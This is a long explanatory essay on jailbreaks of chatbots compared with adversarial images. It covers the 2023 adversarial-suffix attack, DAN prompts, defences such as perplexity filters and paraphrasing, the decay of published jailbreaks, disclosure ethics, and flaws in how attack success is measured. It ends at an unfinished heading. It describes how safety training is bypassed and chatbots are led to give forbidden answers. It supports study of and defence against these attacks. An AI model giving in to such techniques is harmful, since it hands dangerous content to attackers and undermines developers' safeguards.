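Zou and colleagues' main finding still holds. GPT-3.5 refused nearly every request without a suffix and stopped refusing most of them with one, which means its safety training had failed at its purpose. Their rates are much weaker evidence that the answers would have been useful to a criminal.

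### The argument from failed image defences

Zou and colleagues also used their results to make an argument about the future, which rests on the history of image attacks:

1. After a decade of research, attacks on image classifiers still work.
2. Hardly anyone uses the best defences in practice. They take too much computing, they make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and they usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack.
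3. Attacks on language models may follow the same pattern.
4. Developers should therefore consider replacing their current approach, which takes a model that can already produce harmful text and tries to repair it afterwards.

In the paper, Zou and colleagues wrote cautiously that it "remains to be seen" how the contest between attack and defence would go for language models. On the accompanying website, they suggested that the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable.

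The claims about images have held up well. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust classifiers are still between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than a typical undefended one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a defended classifier whose accuracy falls from 79.1% on ordinary photographs to 53.1% when an attacker may move each colour value by up to four steps on the 255-step scale of an image file. The panda's values moved by one step on the same scale. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, call resistance to such small changes a "toy" problem that researchers have largely failed to solve.

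The third premise is the weak point, because a decade of failure to stop image attacks is evidence about chatbots only if suffixes share the properties that made pixel noise so hard to defend against.

### How much is a suffix like pixel noise?

Both attacks come from an automatic search that uses a model's weights. When a developer blocks a DAN prompt, a person has to think of another, whereas a program can keep producing suffixes for as long as someone pays for the computing. However, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that finding a suffix takes between 100,000 and a million times as much computing as attacking an image. The panda image took one gradient calculation, while the suffix search took 513,000 model evaluations.

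The other real similarity is transfer between models, which was uneven for suffixes, as it had been for Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers. Zou and colleagues noted that their success rate on GPT-3.5 was probably high because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer easily between a model and another trained to imitate it. That does not explain why the suffixes also worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, which probably had less in common with Vicuna.

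Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They also tested 13 open models, and suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on several of them. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between two sizes of Llama 2. The resistant models had been trained to favor preferred answers over worse ones. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to break, even if they normally refused harmful requests.

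The suffixes are easier to notice than the changes made in the image attacks. An altered panda still looks like a panda, but a suffix appears on the screen as nonsense text. This doesn't matter to the attacker, who is also the user, but it gives the developer something to look for.

A suffix also has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how far each pixel value may move. Without that limit, an image attack would be trivial, because anyone could get the label "gibbon" by replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Bomb-making instructions are forbidden however the request is worded, so researchers let the attacker add any text. Zou and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody has to argue about whether the altered text still means the same thing. Rando and colleagues think it makes progress harder to measure, because defences are difficult to compare when the strength of the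 attack isn't fixed.

The failures also differ in kind. GoogLeNet misclassified the panda, whereas a chatbot that answers a request for bomb-making instructions has usually interpreted the request correctly but broken a rule by answering it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to this description. Suffixes tended to transfer better the further they moved a model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusing, although the effect did not appear for every pair of models.

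The chatbot may still be misreading the suffix, even if it reads the request correctly. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that a model treats the nonsense as meaningful text because its internal representation of the nonsense is close to that of the harmful text the search targeted. Zou and colleagues noticed something similar in a few of their suffixes, which contained readable fragments of instructions that matched what they wanted the chatbot to do.

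Some researchers think chatbots are easier to defend because their failures are broken rules rather than errors. A classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole must still recognise real guacamole, so its developer cannot just remove the label, whereas a chatbot never needs to give anyone instructions for building explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones, and that "never" is hard to define and harder to test.

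### The report in The New York Times

The New York Times published its story online on 27 July 2023, the day the paper came out, and in print the next day. In it, Metz (2023) wrote that "anyone" could get around the safety measures of "any of the leading chatbots" and obtain "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information". The print headline on an inside page was "Researchers Find A.I. Is Easy to Jailbreak".

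Metz gave no success rates, so his readers could not learn that the automatic attack had worked on Claude 2 for only about eight of 388 requests, or that the paper's example of Claude 2 misbehaving also needed a trick that a person had thought up. "Anyone" was fair in that copying a published suffix takes no skill. But Metz also reported that the companies could block the specific strings the researchers had found, so a newcomer might soon have had to run the search themselves.

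Metz makes the comparison with images in a single sentence, saying that experts had tried for nearly a decade to prevent similar attacks on image recognition and had not succeeded. Kolter's remark that "there is no obvious solution" follows immediately, so the older demonstrations appear in the story as a reason to expect that chatbots would stay vulnerable. The story doesn't include the panda example or explain how an altered picture works, and its photographs are of the researchers.

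Metz asked two outside experts for their reactions. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails, and said a steady run of such discoveries could lead to legislation. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test the model behind ChatGPT before its release, said the work showed "very clearly" how brittle the defences were. The results support Ovadya's claim for the safety training of GPT-3.5. They are less clear for Claude 2, which resisted far better and seems to have had a separate filter on its chat page. Jha's prediction about the industry depended on whether the attack would keep working, which nobody yet knew.

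The companies accepted the finding and promised improvements. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said there was "more work to be done", and OpenAI thanked the researchers for telling it about the attack. TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* repeated Kolter's statement to Wired that his group knew of no way to patch the problem.

Fredrikson described the immediate danger in calmer terms than the Times story did. He told his university that the direct harm from chatbots' toxic answers at that point "may not be especially severe". He worried about later systems that would act without human supervision, which an attacker might hijack in the same way.

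Metz wrote at length about the dispute over open models. Meta had recently decided to let anyone use its technology, and critics said this could spread powerful AI with few controls. Meta replied that openness speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks, and other supporters argued that closed models give a few companies too much control. The paper's findings supported both sides. Someone could develop an attack on a small free model and then use it against a large closed one, as Fredrikson pointed out, but outside researchers could find the flaw only because they had open models to work on. Meta's decision also only partly explained why the attack worked. Vicuna was probably useful against GPT-3.5 because it imitated ChatGPT, whose answers anyone could collect even though OpenAI kept its weights secret.

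### What became of the suffixes

In a paper of September 2023, Jain and colleagues tried several simple defences from image research on the new attack. One was a filter that looks for unnatural text. Given the beginning of a text, a language model can estimate how probable each next piece is. The filter averages these estimates into a number called perplexity:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

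- n is the number of pieces in the text.
- xᵢ is the piece at position i.
- p is the probability the model gave that piece after seeing everything before it.

The perplexity would be 10 if every piece had a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if every piece had a probability of one in ten thousand. Ordinary writing has a low perplexity, while a nonsense suffix has a very high one. The researchers set the filter's limit at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's requests without suffixes, so that none of those requests would trigger it.

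The filter caught essentially every suffix on five open models. The basic version also flagged about 6% of innocent requests, and a version that checks short stretches of text separately flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues thought a service could not turn away that many customers, and suggested using the filter to pick out requests for further checks.

Zou and colleagues had expected detectors to fail, as detectors for altered images always had. But when Jain and colleagues searched for suffixes that were both effective and natural enough to pass a detector, the search program had difficulty finding them. Against an image classifier, they would have expected an attacker to meet both requirements quickly. The comparison with images had been too pessimistic about detectors, at least for the search programs of 2023.

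A second defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before passing it to the target model. The paraphrase usually kept the meaning and lost the suffix. On Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix, but the quality of its answers to ordinary requests also fell by about 10%. On Alpaca, another open model, the success rate fell only from 96% to 88%. Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

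Adversarial training, the strongest defence against image attacks, did worst against suffixes. It adds freshly made attacks to a model's training examples, which is practical when each attack takes a fraction of a second to make, as with images, but a suffix could take hours. Jain and colleagues trained on attacks written by people instead, and the suffixes still succeeded about 95% of the time.

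They left open whether better search programs would put chatbots in the same position as image classifiers. Many people have since worked on such programs. Zou and colleagues later reported that their work had been cited more than 400 times in less than a year, and *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs new search methods on its own.

Newer models, however, have been much harder to break this way. Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and their stricter judge counted only 4.0% of attempts as successes, although they ran a fairly short search. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested transfer in prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. Suffixes built on a small Qwen model worked between 22% and 30% of the time on much larger Qwen models. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet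 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that a newer kind of suffix transfers well to several closed models. Developers have also added safeguard classifiers, so a suffix that gets past a model's safety training may still fail against the product.

Automatic search found worse failures in image classifiers than people could, but Rando and colleagues write that the strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts, who use role-play, persuasion and long conversations.

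## Why did jailbreaks displace perturbed images in public debate, and how far?

The attacks the public came to know are the ones people write in ordinary language. A failure can be famous among researchers and still play no part in public debate. Here, a demonstration has a public role if people understand it at a glance, people outside the field can reproduce it, and it illustrates a general claim about AI.

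### The panda, DAN and the suffixes

The panda picture is easy to understand because everyone can recognise a panda. Readers do have to trust the caption, since the altered photograph looks ordinary and doesn't show how GoogLeNet classified it. The picture also illustrates the general claim that a network can do well on normal photographs without recognising things the way people do. But hardly anyone outside the field could make a similar picture.

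Policy writers had more use for the stop sign, because a car that misreads a sign could kill someone. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2019) warned that attacks on AI exploit limitations of the algorithms that "currently cannot be fixed". Its example was a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car see a stop sign as a green light. In the sticker experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, the stop sign was misread as a speed limit sign. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes the stickers as making it look like a yield sign. Since the error differs between accounts, writers were probably using the stop sign more as an illustration than as a report of a particular experiment.

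DAN meets all three conditions, with some qualifications. The screenshots showed a refusal next to an answer, so even someone who had never used ChatGPT could see that a rule had been broken. Anyone with an account could try the prompt, although it failed for many who did. It also stood for a general claim about ChatGPT's rules, but people disagreed about whether it showed that they were too weak or too strict.

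The suffixes had the best evidence behind them but were the hardest to understand. A reader can see that a line of gibberish got the chatbot to answer, but nothing on the screen suggests why. Anyone can copy a suffix, but making one requires a program, an open model and a lot of computing. Still, the suffixes supported a stronger general claim than DAN did, because Zou and colleagues could say their method produced a virtually unlimited number of attacks. Specialists still return to that claim. In June 2026 Willison, commenting on the dispute over Fable 5, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks in the 2023 paper.

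### Why jailbreaks spread

The most obvious change in late 2022 was that the public began to use the kind of system being attacked. Image classifiers mostly ran inside other products, and few people had ever seen one label an image. But ChatGPT users knew how the chatbot normally answered and could recognise an odd reply.

Attacking the system also became much easier. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) point out that altering a digital image still takes a high level of technical skill, even with the mature tools researchers now have, while a chatbot can be attacked in plain language. They contrast this with earlier hacking, where getting around a phone maker's controls took specialist knowledge. Disguising words to get an email past a spam filter took very little, but such tricks had never mattered much. With chatbots, an attack that needed little knowledge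 could embarrass a large company within hours of a product's release.

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. They included an artist, a game designer, someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm, and employees of Microsoft and Google. This group was broader than the people who had been making adversarial images, but it was not representative of the public. Half had a postgraduate degree, and the researchers had started with the people who were most active in online discussions.

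An experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, described by Inie and colleagues, gives better evidence about ordinary users. People with no training in computing and no expertise in language models were able to jailbreak the models effectively, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

A case from late 2023 suggests that public use of a system was not enough by itself to make attacks on it popular. By then Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat accepted pictures, so people were using chatbots that an altered image could fool. *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*, an article by Zhang in the South China Morning Post, reported that researchers had got Bard to mistake a giant panda's face for a woman and Bing Chat to mistake a bald eagle for a cat and a dog. The timing was good for attracting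 attention, since governments were just then signing a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. Even so, no popular craze for altering pictures seems to have followed. The attack may have been too hard for most people to copy, but a misnamed panda is also less shocking than instructions for a bomb, and one case cannot separate the two reasons.

Ease of sharing, another common explanation, doesn't by itself set jailbreaks apart, because the panda picture was just as easy to post as text or a screenshot. But a DAN post often came with the prompt, so readers could repeat the result themselves. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, or very roughly 400 words, which was too long for an ordinary tweet in early 2023. Screenshots therefore mostly showed the result, and people went to the forums for the text.

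One such forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, gained 12,800 members in six months, placing it among the top 5% of Reddit's forums. Shen and colleagues found that comments under shared prompts often discussed whether the prompts worked, which was a kind of public replication, though a very unsystematic one. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks in the collection. Some users there offered a prompt and a model together as a service, so visitors did not have to paste the text themselves.

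The forbidden content was also newsworthy. Metz used a request for a bomb-making tutorial as the main example in his New York Times story on the suffixes. But several of the most popular chatbot stories contained nothing dangerous. The poem about a useless parcel company and the one-dollar car were funny, and each embarrassed a business. In early 2023 almost anything ChatGPT did was news, so its failures would have attracted attention anyway.

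Ease of attack seems to be the most important of these explanations. The suffixes were also text, worked on the same public chatbots as DAN, and unlocked the same kinds of forbidden content, and their effects were better measured. Yet later writers tend to name DAN when they introduce jailbreaks to outsiders. DAN came seven months earlier and had a memorable character, which must have helped, but a student could also write it in an evening, and thousands of other people could then reword it.

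### Has anyone counted the coverage?

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of news stories about altered images and about jailbreaks, which would be the best evidence of displacement. Other analyses of AI news are relevant but do not settle the question.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's release by sorting sentences according to the situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. Warnings made up a much larger share afterwards, and references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no further explanation became more frequent. Journalists could evidently write more alarming stories without describing any particular failure, so this change does not by itself show that jailbreaks had become the standard example of AI failure.

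*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news about AI, and notes that research on news content had not engaged with AI risks. If total coverage grew quickly, stories about jailbreaks could have multiplied without taking space from altered images. "Displaced" would then be partly wrong, since jailbreaks would have reached readers who had never heard of the panda image.

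*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted news by type of risk and found that the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems were not among the leading topics. No country in the study devoted more than 20.0% of its articles to this category. The category is too broad to help much here, because a misread stop sign and a chatbot that ignores its rules could both belong in it. A jailbreak could also reasonably be classed as misuse.

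Word counts in policy documents are also hard to interpret. According to an opinion article from the University of Edinburgh, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 uses the words "adversarial" or "adversary" 32 times. Researchers use both words for attacks on image classifiers and on chatbots, so the count indicates that attacks mattered to the report's writers but not which kind they had in mind.

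### Which example do writers choose?

The remaining evidence is the examples that individual writers choose, which are mixed. This evidence is weak because anyone could assemble a list to support either answer.

A 2024 article in Nature about attacks on chatbots still opened with the panda, more than a year after DAN had become famous. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* opens instead with a cartoon monster, covered in tentacles and eyes, wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask represents the training that makes a chatbot's answers acceptable. The cartoon is easy to understand and makes a general claim, but it is not evidence, because it isn't based on a failure that a reader could check.

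By 2026, policy writers could choose from jailbreaks much newer than DAN. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5. The text opens with that dispute, but its first figure shows DAN. The figure, taken from Shen and colleagues, shows a chatbot refusing a harmful question, then answering the same question when DAN's text is added. The layout is much like the panda picture's, where a correct result becomes a wrong one after the researchers add something to the input.

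CNAS uses DAN mainly to explain the term "jailbreak" and to recall a time when chatbots were "trivial to jailbreak". It describes DAN as a prompt that could be added to almost any request, though many Reddit users could not get it to work that broadly in February 2023. To show the current state of attacks, CNAS uses a technique from February 2026 and gives it its own figure. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* also presents the "notorious" DAN as history, before describing how much harder chatbots have become to break.

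Writers thus now use DAN as they used the panda for years, as an old and simple example to introduce a subject whose current problems look quite different. They still use the panda to explain why neural networks fail in strange ways at all. Jailbreaks displaced perturbed images most in arguments about what the public could make a chatbot do, where the panda had never been used much.

### How long does a demonstration last?

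A publisher can print the panda in a newspaper or a textbook without helping anyone do harm. The printed version is not a working attack, because a printer would be unlikely to preserve such a small perturbation. But anyone with the original image file and the same copy of GoogLeNet should still get "gibbon" today, because nobody has changed that copy's weights.

A printed jailbreak, by contrast, is the attack itself, and a reader only has to type it in. Metz's story in The New York Times included a complete suffix. Published jailbreaks usually stop working, though, at least in their original wording. Shen and colleagues tested this by putting the same restricted questions to three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates, using 55 prompts from the largest clusters of similar jailbreaks and 129 from the smaller ones.

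| Share of questions answered | 1 March 2023 | 13 June 2023 | 6 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Prompts from the largest clusters, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Prompts from the largest clusters, best | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Prompts from smaller clusters, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Prompts from smaller clusters, best | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

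The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them failed on the November version. By then, GPT-3.5 on average answered far more of the questions when the researchers asked them directly than when they used a well-known jailbreak.

The less popular prompts held up slightly better. Three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, and two of these came from Discord, where some users had asked others not to pass their prompts on. This fits the idea that publicized jailbreaks stop working sooner because developers can block the prompts they see. But the difference between the averages is small, and the best of the 129 less popular prompts would probably beat the best of the 55 popular ones even if publicity had no effect.

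Fixes also tend to block a particular prompt but leave the idea behind it usable. Shen and colleagues used programs to reword the old prompts and needed, on average, fewer than ten attempts to produce a version that worked better than the original did by then. AI Frontiers describes the same pattern over a longer period, in which OpenAI patched many of the shared exploits but new variants kept appearing.

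How long a demonstration keeps working depends more on who controls the model than on whether the attack uses images or text. A suffix built for Vicuna will keep working against that version of Vicuna for as long as someone has a copy, as the altered panda image does against GoogLeNet. Google could change Bard at any time, so the altered panda image that fooled Bard was as likely to stop working as any jailbreak. Most public demonstrations after 2022 involved commercial chatbots that ran on their developers' computers, so most could stop working when the developers changed the model.

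The DAN screenshots survive, but outsiders can't check them by putting the same prompt to the ChatGPT of December 2022. Zou and colleagues partly got around this problem on their website, where the example conversations are fixed text rather than live chatbot output. Visitors can read what ChatGPT answered in 2023, but they have to trust that the researchers recorded it accurately. The researchers chose examples that were vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm, so the most convincing failures are probably not shown.

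### Should a researcher publish a working attack?

Computer security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the company has time to fix it. Zou and colleagues did this too, but with little notice. They told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the suffixes earlier in the week they published their paper.

Accounts differ on how much the researchers published. According to Metz, they revealed some suffixes in the paper and held others back to prevent widespread misuse. On their website, they wrote that they believed it proper to disclose the research "in full", including the code. These accounts can both be true if the researchers released the whole method but withheld some of the suffixes it produced. Withholding them protected mainly against people who wanted a ready-made string and would not run the search themselves.

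Zou and colleagues justified releasing the rest by arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones were already in the research literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They added that handwritten jailbreaks were widely available, so the suffixes added little harm "for the time being". They recognised that this last argument would weaken once people let language models take actions on their own, because the risks would grow. The argument also depends on other jailbreaks being in circulation, so it would be a poor defence for publishing the only method that works on a well-protected model.

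Shen and colleagues had less to decide, since every prompt they collected was already online. They released the whole dataset and did not try to identify the people behind the accounts. They also reported their findings to four developers, including OpenAI, and to FlowGPT, one of the websites where users shared the prompts. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. A researcher who warns a company privately may never learn whether the warning had any effect.

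CNAS suggests that officials consider publication when they judge how serious a jailbreak is. One of its criteria, diffusion, is how many people can obtain or reproduce the attack. Diffusion is low for a method known only to one sophisticated team and high for a prompt published openly. By this measure, posting a jailbreak to prove that it is dangerous increases the danger. The panda image, by contrast, is harmless however many people see it. CNAS also wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to run a process for authorising public disclosure, a decision that researchers and hobbyists have so far mostly made themselves.

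Pliny the Liberator, one of the best-known hobbyists, has already become more cautious for a different reason. The pseudonymous jailbreaker is known for posting jailbreaks publicly, but withheld one in July 2026 for fear of "more model bans". The government had only just lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and users regained access to the model on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

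Zou and colleagues had held back suffixes because criminals might use them, whereas Pliny worried about how a government might respond. Someone who fears misuse has good reason to report a jailbreak privately to the developer or to officials, but someone who fears a ban may prefer that officials never hear of it. If the prompt stays secret, outsiders cannot check how much it unlocks, and the developer may not learn what needs fixing.

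## What can each kind of demonstration show about reliability?

A jailbreak that anyone can repeat proves that a model can fail. Readers often take it to prove more, because it is easy to confuse three claims:

- Existence: the system fails on at least one input.
- Frequency: the system fails on a large share of some stated set of inputs.
- Spontaneity: the system fails in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it fail.

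Red-teaming, an authorised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, often aims only to show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this an "existence proof" and consider it valuable because it can uncover failures nobody had thought to look for. They object when researchers compare success rates that do not measure the same thing.

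| | Existence | Frequency | Spontaneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Yes, and anyone with the file and the model can check | Not from one picture, but a whole test set shows how often the attack works | No |
| Chatbot screenshot | Yes, if it is genuine | No | Only if the user made an ordinary request |
| Measured suffix attack | Yes | Yes, for the models and requests in the test | No |

The panda picture is least useful for showing that a model will fail without an attacker. The effects of random changes of that size mostly cancel out, so a camera would almost never produce such a perturbation by accident. An ordinary user wouldn't type an adversarial suffix by chance either.

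### Five hundred successes, 99,500 failures

Suppose a prompt works once in every 200 attempts, and people try it 100,000 times:

100,000 × 1/200 = 500

If a prompt works once in every 200 attempts and people try it 100,000 times, they have about 500 successes to post. Few people will post a refusal, so most of the other 99,500 attempts go unseen. Readers would see the same number of successes if the prompt worked half the time and people had tried it only 1,000 times. Calculating the success rate requires the number of attempts, which the supplier of the car dealer's chatbot could get from its logs.

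A sceptic who copies the prompt and tries it once has a 99.5% chance of failing to reproduce the result, and might naturally conclude that the screenshots were fake even if they were all real.

One persistent person can also make a rare failure likely. If each try succeeds independently 1% of the time, the formula used earlier for PaLM-2's eight answers gives the chance of at least one success in 100 tries:

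1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A researcher could report a success rate of 1% or 63% for the same model, depending on whether they calculate it per answer or per request.

Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and the suffix attack on only 31%. The new jailbreak got 392 answers to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the suffix attack got a single answer. A method that would work on 1% of tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers very random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

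The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but real requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. If a model always complies with one request in 100 and never with the other 99, its average success rate per try is 1%, but repeating every request 100 times would still succeed on only 1% of the requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown quantity.

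Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to their stricter judge, and about 42% did according to their own informal reading. A single screenshot of a refusal or a failure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails.

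To measure whether an attack is dependable, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten independent tries, but it has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding in all ten.

### Faked, edited and unrepeatable screenshots

The screenshots discussed so far were all genuine. In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to everyone in the United States, and users soon shared screenshots of absurd answers. In a response titled *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged that some were real. One summary had answered "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Others drew on jokes in discussion forums, such as the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

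Google also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some appeared to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, and Google wrote that these results "never appeared". Quartz quoted Google's complaint but, in the same article, presented as real a viral screenshot of an AI Overview telling a depressed user to jump off a bridge. Google did not mention that screenshot specifically, but depression was among the topics it listed. Google had an obvious reason to disown the worst examples, and outsiders had no record of past answers to check its denials against.

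Screenshots are easy to fake, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the user crops out earlier messages. Without Bakke's instruction to agree with everything, for example, the chatbot would appear to have offered the one-dollar car unprompted.

Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. Repeating the failure would be good evidence that the screenshot was real, but getting a normal answer would prove little, because Google had already made more than a dozen technical changes in response to the examples. A screenshot is much better evidence if it comes with the full conversation, the model's version and the number of attempts, but hardly any of the famous screenshots came with these details.

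### Why is a forbidden answer harder to score than a wrong label?

A measured attack avoids most of these problems because the researchers record failures as well as successes. But they still have to decide which attempts succeeded, and Rando and colleagues complain that jailbreaks have no test as clear as comparing a classifier's label with the correct one.

Some outputs that look harmful reveal no weakness. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot may produce forbidden words without telling the user anything new. Even a human reader may be unable to score an answer. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts have trouble judging whether bomb-making instructions would work.

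Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe a grey area between a refusal and a harmful answer. For example, a chatbot may agree to help and then give wrong instructions, and human raters may disagree about whether that counts as a harmful answer. Developers also want different behaviour from their models. Some tests count copying copyrighted text as a failure, although not every developer has trained its models to avoid it. Scores on such tests therefore reflect both whether an attack changed the model's behaviour and whether the developer had ever tried to prevent that behaviour.

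The test requests can be wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used set of requests meant to break AI companies' rules, and found that it included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were allowed. A model that answers the allowed requests is working as intended, but the test counts its answers as failures.

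Most researchers now use a language model to judge answers, since reading thousands of them is slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked this practice against 6,642 answers that people had labelled. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. On a balanced selection of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. One judge correctly classified 45% of a Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a Gemma model's.

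Those figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary testing, because the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which judges classify easily. But the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes in a reported success rate. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. It could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to wrongly flag an answer as harmful.

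Judges can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the rate that a researcher can expect to measure as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

- α is the true success rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

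Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on both models. For the first model, the judge correctly labels 76% of the successes but also counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, even though the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly.

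A developer can also get a misleadingly good result. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case where the developer uses the test's own judge as a filter and blocks everything it flags. The product would then get a perfect safety score, even if the judge missed harmful outputs.

Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests. One would check only whether a model uses slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another would train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input, so that researchers know in advance that a successful attack exists. These tests would give more reliable results on a less important question, and Schwinn and colleagues concede that the tests could become less relevant to real threats. People have broken most leading models with simple rewordings that automatic attacks had missed, and a test about slurs or keys might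 miss them too.

### The cat, the guacamole and nine thousand papers

Carlini showed his altered photograph of a cat in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk at the Vienna Alignment Workshop (2024). The classifier had labelled the original "tabby cat" with 88% confidence and the altered version "guacamole" with 99%. "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole," he said, but he took the mistake as a sign of a weakness in all machine-learning models.

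One picture can't support such a broad claim. Carlini's better evidence is the history of attempts to fix the problem. A five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, and a researcher can test a defence automatically, so this should have been one of the easier problems in the field. By his count, researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on it in ten years and made very limited progress. His list of papers on adversarial examples had reached 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

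Many of the defences in those papers did not work. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies that got past more than 50 defences from leading conferences. Carlini gave a recent example from a top computer security conference. The defended classifier correctly identified about 92% of ordinary pictures in a standard collection. When he ran the defence's own test attack on a sample, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%, which should have been a warning, because an attack is meant to lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

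He also looked at the best work. In 2020, accuracy under attack on the same collection seemed on course to reach roughly 90% by 2024, but it levelled off. On a harder collection of photographs, it has improved slowly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists a defended classifier from 2020 that classifies 70.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 40.0% under a standard attack. A smaller one from 2023 reaches 75.0% and 53.6%, so it still gets almost half the photographs wrong under attack.

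The repeated failures make it hard to dismiss the guacamole cat as a quirk of one network, but they do not show that chatbots must have the same weakness. Carlini accepted that the image problem may have been too hard, because researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model and could change any pixel. He agreed that text might be easier to defend, since a written request has far fewer possible variations than a picture. He worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence for text worked. He said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but he did not think anyone could do that for a language model.

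### Most users are not attackers

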